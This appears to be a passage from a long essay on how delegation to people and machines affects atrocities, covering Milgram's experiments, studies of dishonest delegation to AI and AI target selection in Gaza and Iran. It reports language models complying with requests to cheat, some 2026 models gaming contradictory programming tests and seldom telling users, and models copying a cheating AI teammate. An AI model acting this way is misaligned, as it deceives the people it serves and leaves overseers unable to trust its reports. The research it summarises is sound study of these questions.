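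Machines that could find and kill Tutsi without local help would have made this resistance useless from the first day. They would also have taken no bribes. The burgomaster of Nyamabuye sometimes freed people at roadblocks by giving the guards money for beer, and the extremist radio station scolded killers for letting Tutsi buy their lives. Delay could also save people, because the RPF was advancing. Thousands of Tutsi had gathered around the Catholic centre at Kabgayi, in Gitarama, some with the help of local officials. Soldiers and militiamen took people away from the camps there and were preparing a general attack when the RPF arrived in early June.

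## Obedience and delegation in the laboratory

The historical cases differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one condition, such as distance from the victim. Experimenters can change one condition and keep the others the same, but they cannot ask anybody to kill. Psychologists have instead asked volunteers to give electric shocks, real or fake, and more recently to cheat for money through a machine.

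### Milgram's shock generator

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the best-known of these experiments between August 1961 and May 1962. A volunteer came for what he thought was a study of memory and met a man who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the teacher and the other man the learner. The experimenter attached an electrode to the learner's wrist in the next room and sat the teacher at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. Labels near the top of the range warned of severe danger. The experimenter told the teacher to test the learner on pairs of words and give him a stronger shock after each mistake.

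The shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

Milgram's first paper, in 1963, covered 40 men aged 20 to 50. The learner made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent, and the teacher had to treat silence as a wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that five men refused to continue after 300 volts and four after 315. Another five stopped later, and the remaining 26, or 65 per cent, went to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read a description of the experiment had expected roughly one person in a thousand to do so.

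Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them and found that 43.6 per cent of the 740 participants gave every shock. The rate varied widely between versions.

| Version | Gave every shock | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another person presses the switches | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
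| Learner in the next room, cries out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Fewer people obeyed when the learner was closer, as Bauman's theory of distance predicts. But almost a third continued to the end while holding the learner's hand in place, and most of the men in the firing squads at Józefów kept shooting at point-blank range.

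The version with the highest rate, in which 37 of 40 participants went to the end, is the closest to a cog's work. The participant only read out the words while another apparent volunteer pressed the switches. The policemen at Łomazy did something similar when they left most of the shooting to auxiliaries. Part of the effect may come from seeing somebody else obey, since 29 of 40 went to the end when two other teachers urged the participant to continue but he still had to press the switches himself. The further rise to 37 probably reflects the easier job. None of the ten psychology textbooks that Haslam and colleagues checked mentioned this version.

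Two of Milgram's other results fit the history less well. When participants could choose the voltage, only one in 40 gave the maximum, whereas Eichmann and the Soviet police chiefs who asked for higher quotas went beyond their orders. Participants also needed closer supervision than many real perpetrators did. Obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left the room, but most of Major Trapp's men kept shooting although he put little pressure on them.

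### The agentic state and its rivals

Milgram thought that people normally direct their own behaviour and feel responsible for it. Under an authority, they may enter what he called the agentic state, in which they see themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for the result. This resembles the cog account's psychological claim, except that Milgram's participants were not indifferent. Many were acutely stressed because they believed they were hurting somebody.

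Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend this explanation but describe evidence that fits it poorly. Milgram asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. Those who had obeyed to the end assigned the experimenter only slightly more than they assigned themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people may have blamed themselves only once they had time to reflect.

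The experimenter's first three prompts were requests, which generally worked. The fourth was the only direct order, and participants always refused it. This is another difficulty, because someone who felt like the experimenter's instrument should have responded best to an order. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from an authority is already an implicit command, and that the fourth prompt contradicted an earlier assurance that participants could leave.

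Participants may have obeyed simply because they dreaded a confrontation. An average of 11 per cent went to the end in the versions where they could stop without openly defying the experimenter, compared with 55 per cent in those where they could not. A policeman from Battalion 101 similarly explained that nobody wants to look like a coward, although he feared his comrades' opinion more than his commander's.

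The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who worked on *Meta-Milgram*) reject the agentic state. They argue that participants obeyed because they identified with science and thought the experiment worthwhile, an explanation they call engaged followership. *Engaged followership and toxic science* cites interviews in which 11 of 46 participants said, without prompting, that the experiment's importance had persuaded them to continue. Obedience also fell to 48 per cent when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a commercial building in Bridgeport. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam and Reicher add that Milgram reconciled participants to what they had done by convincing them that scientific progress justified causing suffering.

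This view can account for people who do terrible things for a cause without hating anyone. But the laboratory evidence for it is thin. Three-quarters of the people interviewed did not volunteer this reason, and the move to Bridgeport had no reliable effect once Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were in a commercial marketing test.

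### Did they believe the shocks were real?

In Milgram's archive, Gina Perry, a historian of science, found more basic problems with his experiments. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prompts, so some participants faced more pressure than Milgram reported. She also found an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, of how far participants had believed the learner was in pain.

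Perry and three colleagues re-examined 656 questionnaires from Milgram's obedience experiments. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that 56 per cent of these participants had refused at some point, and that those who believed the learner was in pain were about two and a half times as likely to refuse. According to *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, participants who fully believed the shocks were real gave lower shocks on average than the others in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment.

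If Perry is right, Milgram's headline obedience rate partly reflects how many participants realised the shocks were fake. But participants filled in the questionnaires afterwards, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a strong reason to say he had never believed the shocks were real. Disbelief also cannot easily explain why so many participants were distressed.

Ethical rules now prevent an exact repetition of Milgram's experiment, so in 2006 Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University screened his participants and stopped at 150 volts, the tenth switch. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* reports that obedience was "only slightly lower" than in Milgram's day. Grzyb and Dolinski used a similar procedure in Poland, and 36 of the 40 people in the standard role reached 150 volts. In another group, participants first spent about eight minutes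 teaching the learner the answers, and 31 of 40 reached 150 volts. That difference could easily be chance, although the experimenter had to prompt this group more often. These studies suggest that people still obey in the early stages, but they don't show how many would continue to 450 volts.

Burger also let some participants see another person refuse without consequences. He reports, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2017), that this had no apparent effect on obedience. In Milgram's version with two refusers, obedience fell to 10 per cent. The procedures differed in other ways, but one dissenter may be much easier to ignore than two. That would help to explain why so few men followed Schimke at Józefów.

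### What the experiments can say about genocide

Milgram began his sessions as the hearings in Eichmann's trial were ending, and readers soon connected the two. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that this link, together with selective reporting, turned a demonstration of social pressure into a conclusion about human nature. Milgram had also adjusted his procedure in advance to produce high obedience, according to Russell's account of its development. The 65 per cent obedience rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would obey an order to kill. The differences in obedience between versions of the experiment are more useful, because the same laboratory ran them all.

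Comparisons between Milgram's experiments and the Holocaust need care. The opinion article *The Nazis were not 'just following orders'* (spiked, 2020) stresses that the experimenter assured participants the shocks would cause no permanent harm, whereas Holocaust perpetrators knew their victims would die. Nobody had spent years teaching the participants to despise the learner. They also had to decide under pressure in a single session, while the men of Battalion 101 went on killing for more than a year and could think about it between massacres. Milgram's results make it more believable that an indirect job weakens resistance, but they cannot explain why an official would look for more people to kill.

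### Ordering a person and ordering a robot

Later experimenters removed the problem of disbelief by giving real shocks. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, put women in groups of three who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The shocks were painful but safe, and everyone had felt them while setting her own pain threshold. Each shock earned five cents for the person who chose it. Participants gave an average of 29 shocks in 60 rounds when they decided for themselves as agents and ordered almost 32 as commanders, a small but statistically significant difference. They rated their own responsibility at 89 per cent when they acted freely and 41 per cent when they followed a commander's orders.

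Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, then compared a human agent with a robot, a simple device that pressed the chosen button. People ordered about as many shocks with either one, averaging about 24 out of 60 in the first study and between 22 and 23 in the second. In the second study, commanders felt more responsible when they used the robot, at 86 per cent compared with 76 for the human agent, perhaps because they could not share the blame with it. The first study found no clear difference in how responsible they felt.

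This is evidence against the idea that people automatically become crueller when a machine carries out their orders. But the human agent was working with the researchers and never refused, so the experiment did not test what happens when a machine replaces a person who might refuse.

In another part of the experiment, participants only passed on the experimenter's orders. They felt less responsible in this role, rating their responsibility at about 56 per cent. Even so, 20 of the 88 people in the two studies withheld at least some of the shocks that the experimenter had ordered.

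### Cheating by turning a dial

The robot in these experiments received an explicit order each time. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the instructions can be vaguer. In their first study, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die on a screen. They earned one cent for every point reported, so honest reports paid 35 cents and reporting a six every time paid 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to use a simple program, and the researchers assigned each person one of three ways to instruct it.

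| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose the number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports | about 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

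In a second study, 205 people reported the rolls themselves and another 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of the 596 delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues explain the results by how wrong cheating feels. Someone who writes a rule to report a six whenever the die shows a one has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't, and so can avoid thinking of it as cheating.

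The 15 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about one time in seven, or 14 per cent. But random choice cannot explain all of the apparent cheating, because between a third and a half of those who counted as cheats chose maximum profit, and random choice would have put only a sixth of them there. The main result also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

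A more important limit is that nobody in these two studies used a dial to instruct a human assistant. Superiors can be vague with people too. Officials in Rwanda told villagers to find the "enemy" without always saying what to do with him. Köbis and colleagues have therefore shown that vague delegation to a machine encourages cheating, but not that it encourages more cheating than vague delegation to a person.

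### Who carries out the dishonest instruction?

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human agent and a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. They asked both for about the same amount of cheating. The researchers then gave the instructions to the model GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus by following them.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that nearly all the agents, human and machine, obeyed honest instructions. When asked to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent of people complied, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. Three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also usually complied.

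Köbis and colleagues repeated the test with a tax game, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. The 35 per cent tax went to the Red Cross. This time participants asked for slightly more cheating from the machine than from a human agent, telling it to declare 83 per cent of their income on average, compared with 85 per cent. When they asked for maximum cheating, 26 per cent of human agents and 61 per cent of GPT-4's responses complied in full. But human agents and GPT-4 were equally likely, at 35 per cent, to declare all the income. Most of the other human agents compromised by cheating a little, which GPT-4 seldom did.

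At these rates, individual refusal also gives little protection when somebody can keep asking. At 42 per cent compliance, a person looking for a willing cheat needs to ask between two and three people on average. A language model that complies 93 per cent of the time saves little effort, but it spares the person from revealing the plan to people who refuse. In a separate study, participants picked agents based on the agents' past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

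The researchers also added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness made GPT-4 mostly honest in the dice game but left the three newer models mostly cheating. Only an outright ban on misreporting the dice, placed at the end of the user's own message, made all four mostly honest, and a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add such a ban.

### Newer models

All four models are now old. Two experiments from autumn 2026 used newer ones, but both tested whether the models would cheat without being told to, which is a different question. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 600 attempts at programming tasks that could not be completed honestly because one test contradicted the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and nearly always reported the contradiction. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its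 attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. Only 27 per cent of the cheating attempts clearly explained the problem to the user.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put models in teams with another AI agent that cheated, behaved honestly or stayed silent. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 98 per cent of cases with a cheating teammate, 78 per cent with a silent one and 45 per cent with an honest one. Some models can therefore follow an example, as some people do. The two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, but it never read its teammate's messages, so its results provide no evidence about peer influence.

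Some of the models behaved far more uniformly than people did. If a government put copies of one model in thousands of posts, they might all refuse the same order, a larger joint refusal than anything the Danish police managed. But they might equally all comply, and the government could test several models in advance and choose one that did. Its choice of model would then replace the separate decisions of thousands of people who might have refused.

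A machine that refuses could also have unexpected effects on people. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to represent them in their dealings with each other. An agent that increases cooperation at first can eventually leave fewer people who value cooperation, and so fewer who want that kind of agent. The model shows only that this decline is possible under its assumptions.

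### From a few cents to mass killing

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating in the dice game. Nobody suffered physical harm, and even in the tax game the loss fell on a charity's donations. People who will misreport a die roll may recoil from ordering a death, however easy the controls are to use. A committed killer may also not need the excuse that vagueness provides. Soviet leaders, for example, specified in writing how many people to shoot.

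The results for the language models are also hard to extend to mass killing. GPT-4 complied less often in the tax game than in the dice game, perhaps because tax evasion is more obviously wrong. Many commercial models also have stronger safeguards against violent requests than against petty cheating, though a government that trained its own model could leave those safeguards out.

Even so, the dice game shows a weakness in the efficiency argument, which assumes that the order would be the same whether a person or a machine carried it out. In Köbis's experiments, what people asked the machine to do depended on how they instructed it. If the same happened with graver orders, a machine could change who is targeted as well as how quickly the killing is done. The effect would probably be strongest among officials with some scruples, who might give a system a broad security goal but hesitate to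 write a list of names.

One possible safeguard is to make the person in charge spell out each instruction. In the dice game this kept about 75 per cent of people honest, compared with 15 per cent when they only had to set a goal. But it would have done little to stop Ezhov, whose order was already explicit, or the regional chiefs who asked him for permission to shoot more people.

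## AI target selection in Gaza and Iran

In Israel's campaign in Gaza from October 2023 and the American and Israeli war on Iran from February 2026, officers used AI programs for part of the desk work of killing. The programs proposed whom or what to bomb. They are decision-support systems, which means that a person still has to approve each strike. Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepts in its statement *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* that the systems used in Gaza are not autonomous weapons.

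Both wars differ from the earlier cases because the attackers faced armed enemies and described their targets as military. Whether the campaign in Gaza was nevertheless a genocide is disputed.

### How Lavender and Gospel worked

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and the attackers took about 240 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. Most of the public evidence about its targeting software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet that is critical of the war, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Their sources were serving and former intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts.

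+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, describes a system called Gospel that recommends buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said it had produced 100 new targets a day during a short war in 2021, whereas the army had at times found only 50 a year in Gaza. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the army struck more than 5,000 targets there in 2014, which would have taken a century to collect at 50 a year.

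The second system, Lavender, marked people. Six officers who had used AI to select targets during the war told Abraham (2024, *'Lavender'*) that the software used surveillance data to learn the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. They said it then looked for the same characteristics in nearly everyone else in Gaza and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. An Israeli intelligence commander had described a similar machine in a 2021 book. He listed things that might raise a score, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. He thought the machine was necessary because people were a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

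Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names, most of them supposed junior militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, checking only that the target was a man. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, which the air force could then bomb.

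If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong to an armed group. The true number could have been higher, because the rate came from one sample and officers sometimes lowered the threshold afterwards. B. said a lower threshold added policemen and civil defence workers to the list. A common mistake was to track a phone that a militant had given to his son or brother, and checking that the target was male would not reveal this.

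### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military denies most of this. In its reply to the Guardian, which published the story alongside +972, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one, that analysts had to verify every target independently, and that commanders weighed the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each strike. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

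Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer said before the war. Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of a military data science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The officer said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, though he insisted that people made the final decisions. The army therefore seems to have had a system that did roughly what Abraham's sources described.

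The recording does not show how carefully analysts checked the names, since tired officers may skip a full examination even when written orders require it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, tries to reconcile the two accounts and mentions a claim that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets the software proposed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, finds that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems. B.'s figure of 20 seconds is fairly believable because he was describing his own conduct and it reflected badly on him, but other officers may have taken longer.

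Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, even a conscientious analyst would have struggled to spot an error without checking the original intelligence.

### Targets, thresholds and permitted deaths

The software increased the number of targets, but commanders decided who qualified. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and officers spent a long time confirming each man's identity and whereabouts. After 7 October, the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be a target, whatever his rank. This made the list too long for officers to compile by hand, so the army used Lavender to compile it.

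Commanders also limited how many civilians each strike could kill. Two sources said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 in the first weeks, and that on several occasions the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. The army had previously allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants. It generally attacked junior militants with unguided bombs, which often destroyed the whole house, to save its more precise ones.

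The sources disagree about how well officers knew whom they would kill. One told +972 Magazine that the army knew exactly how many civilians were in every home, while another, B., said that in the first week officers could not really tell who was inside. Both could be right if the files listed who lived in each house but nobody checked whether the residents were home.

The number of targets struck allows a rough comparison with earlier wars. The Gaza figures come from +972 Magazine, which took the latest one from the Israeli military. The last two rows come from Newsweek's account of the war on Iran.

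| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | about 190 |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| Gaza, October to November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| Iran, first day, 2026 | more than 1,000 | 1 | more than 1,000 |
| Iran, first month, 2026 | 13,000 | about 30 | about 430 |

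A United Nations inquiry counted 2,251 Palestinian deaths in the 2014 war, or about 44 a day. By 11 November 2023, the new war had killed 11,078 people, according to UN data, or about 310 a day, which is about seven times the 2014 rate. The army was striking roughly four times as many targets a day, and nearly twice as many people died per target. The software can help explain the increase in targets, but the increase in deaths per target is due more to what commanders allowed, including their decision to stop warning some residents with a strike on the roof before the main strike.

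This calculation is crude because both totals include people who died in ground fighting. It also overstates the software's role, since many targets did not depend on Lavender. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rise blocks and public buildings. +972 Magazine's sources said the army bombed these mainly to pressure Hamas by shocking the population. The military told reporters all of them had a legitimate military purpose.

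The bombing was already extremely deadly before the most automated stage began. Two weeks into the war, when officers were only just starting to accept Lavender's list without checking it, the dead included 1,903 children and about 1,000 women. The software may have contributed to these deaths, since Gospel was in use by then and officers were already consulting Lavender.

### The dispute over genocide

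Genocide in international law requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. In April 2024 several UN special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, condemned the use of Lavender and Gospel and spoke of potential genocide, according to OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem and a UN commission of inquiry reached the same conclusion in 2025. Israel and the United States reject the accusation. Israel says it is fighting Hamas, not the Palestinian people, and that civilians die because Hamas operates among them.

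South Africa brought a case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts, but it has not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide. A separate court, the International Criminal Court, issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The charges are war crimes and crimes against humanity, not genocide, and Israel disputes the court's jurisdiction.

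Either side of the dispute over genocidal intent could cite the reporting on Lavender. Using a system to identify militants suggests a military aim, but the reported permission to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant suggests that civilian lives counted for little. Indifference to civilian deaths can be criminal, but it is different from intent to destroy a group.

### Maven and the school at Minab

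The United States used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform from the software company Palantir, to combine intelligence and help select targets in Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

A strike on the first day, 28 February, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The American military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed but nobody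 had adequately updated the intelligence record.

Investigators and journalists have offered several explanations for why nobody caught the mistake, including neglect. Analysts are supposed to check old target data against newer images, but the agency that held the data had long given Iran's navy a low priority, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer.

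Another explanation is haste. Three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts about this. If that is right, people disregarded a check that the software provided.

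Political decisions that did not require AI may have made such haste more likely. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended a programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025. Current and former national security staff told Allam that the administration had also widened the categories of permitted targets and let lower-ranking officials authorise lethal force.

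The remaining explanation is reliance on the software itself. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general who was not part of the inquiry, said he believed a person had made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

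These explanations are compatible. Software can work as intended and still pass on a false record, and an officer with a thousand targets to strike in a day has little time to question any of them. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unpublished Pentagon review attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who worked on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Palantir has an obvious interest in blaming the data, and military leaders have an interest in blaming Palantir's software for their own decisions.

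The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings. In April, investigators gave them to the command responsible for the war, and an official told KEYT that the delay since then was due to further examination of failures going back years. In May, the head of that command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold them at least until after the elections on 3 November (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). It had not published them by 26 November. A UN mission put the toll at 157 and found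 grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Mistakes like this are older than AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators attributed this to errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He adds that militaries could ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm, but rarely do.

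In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. Maven may not have caused the rise in deaths, because the wars and the rules also changed, but the rise is evidence against the claim that such software by itself makes war safer for civilians. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. Those figures are old and have little bearing on Minab, where the main problem was the recorded information about the building.

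### Were the remaining people cogs?

B.'s description of himself largely fits the cog account. He said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. His job was routine, and another officer could presumably have learned it in an afternoon. But such hurried approval predates AI. On its busiest day, the Soviet troika in Omsk spent less than forty seconds on each case, and people had compiled all of its files.

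B. said that everyone he worked with had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The machine "did it coldly", he said, and this made it easier. He was defending the software as a restraint on vengeful soldiers, but his remark also fits Bauman's theory that distance and procedure weaken people's sense of responsibility, because the method let officers who were not indifferent act as if they were.

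Some of them also expanded the pool of targets. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and later thought this had been a serious decision for someone of his rank. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and said that on days when there were too few, officers attacked people with lower scores. They behaved rather like the Soviet police chiefs who asked Moscow for higher quotas, although the low-ranking officer who added 1,200 people did not have to ask anyone.

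If the IDF's account is correct, the analysts examined each case and could stop a strike, so they were not cogs in this sense, and replacing them with software would remove a safeguard. If Abraham's sources are right, the army had already removed most of that safeguard even though it kept the analysts.

There is little public evidence that anyone refused. The officers Abraham quotes voice doubts, but none describes refusing an order to use the list. One who worked with the data science team said he was bothered that the training data counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. An officer called C. explained why stopping one strike made little difference to the campaign: "You have another 36,000 waiting." The men who processed the targets were replaceable, like the policemen at Józefów, and the software had made the targets replaceable too.

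By B.'s account, a single order from commanders restrained the bombing more than any reviewer did. B. said that after the first week commanders cut the permitted number of civilian deaths from 15 to five, which made attacks very difficult because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home. The army later raised the number again.

Israeli intelligence staff have refused other work. In September 2014, 43 reservists and former members of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, said in a public letter that they would not take part in operations against Palestinians in the occupied territories. The unit still developed the tools it used in 2023.

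No refusal by an American analyst or officer over the targets in Iran has become public either. The people who reportedly warned about outdated intelligence came closest to obstructing the strike, but others could ignore them. Maven also used Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" a power grab needs, and to refuse to help with one. According to the Oman Observer, Claude did not create targets directly. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab (The Next Web, June 2026). There is no public sign that Claude refused anything.

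Israeli officers did, however, describe Lavender to journalists, and an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school's site had been struck. Without these disclosures, the public would know much less about either war. But the leaks about Lavender came six months into the war in Gaza, and the official spoke four months after the children died. That was too late to warn anybody, though the disclosures were still useful for holding people to account.

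### More killing, or only faster killing?

Deaths per day, the first measure of efficiency, were much higher in Gaza than in 2014, and the supply of targets was probably one reason. Nobody can calculate deaths per participant for either war, because neither military has published how many people worked on the strikes. +972 Magazine reports that Israel's target division had hundreds of officers and soldiers, but aircrews, mechanics and commanders also took part.

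The share of the target group that the army killed depends on whether the target was militants or Gaza's whole population, which is also what the two sides in the genocide dispute disagree about. In late November 2023 the Israeli army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants, equal to at most 8 per cent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list. The war had by then killed about 14,800 people, or 0.6 per cent of Gaza's population. By either measure, the army had not quickly reached most of the group, even with a very long list.

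The number of people whose cooperation the army needed probably fell most for desk work. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If each name took a full day to investigate, the army would need more than 1,400 officers to finish in the same 26 days. It might have struggled to find that many trained analysts even if all were willing. The army still needed pilots and ground crews, any of whom could refuse.

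More targets seem to have led to more killing in Gaza, as well as faster killing. Officers who had served in 2014 and 2021 told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after striking 100 to 200 a day. That gave commanders a reason to stop, though not a moral one. In 2023 they struck more than 400 targets a day without running out, partly because they could widen the definition of a militant and have the software produce new names. They might still have bombed Gaza heavily without the software, as they did in the first two weeks, but they would have had more trouble finding thousands of junior militants at home with their families.

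In Iran the list of targets ran short despite the software. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the designated targets were mostly exhausted, according to sources cited by Axios, and the war went on. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with success. For targets that were already on a fixed list, such as bases and missile sites, the software may only have made the strikes happen sooner. But speed can add deaths even when the list stays the same. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data for the Minab strike was a failure to take all feasible precautions. The site was a school, which does not belong on any list of military targets, and an analyst could have checked a recent image of it in a few minutes.

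## The dispute over replacing soldiers and officials with machines

An analyst with a few minutes to spare could have kept the school at Minab off the target list. People who want humans to stay in charge of killing often have such an analyst in mind. Defenders of autonomous weapons are more likely to think of a soldier who has hardly slept, has just lost a friend and fires at whatever moves. The two sides disagree partly about which of these people is more typical. But some objections to these weapons would still stand even if machines obeyed the law better than every soldier.

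### Angry soldiers and calm machines

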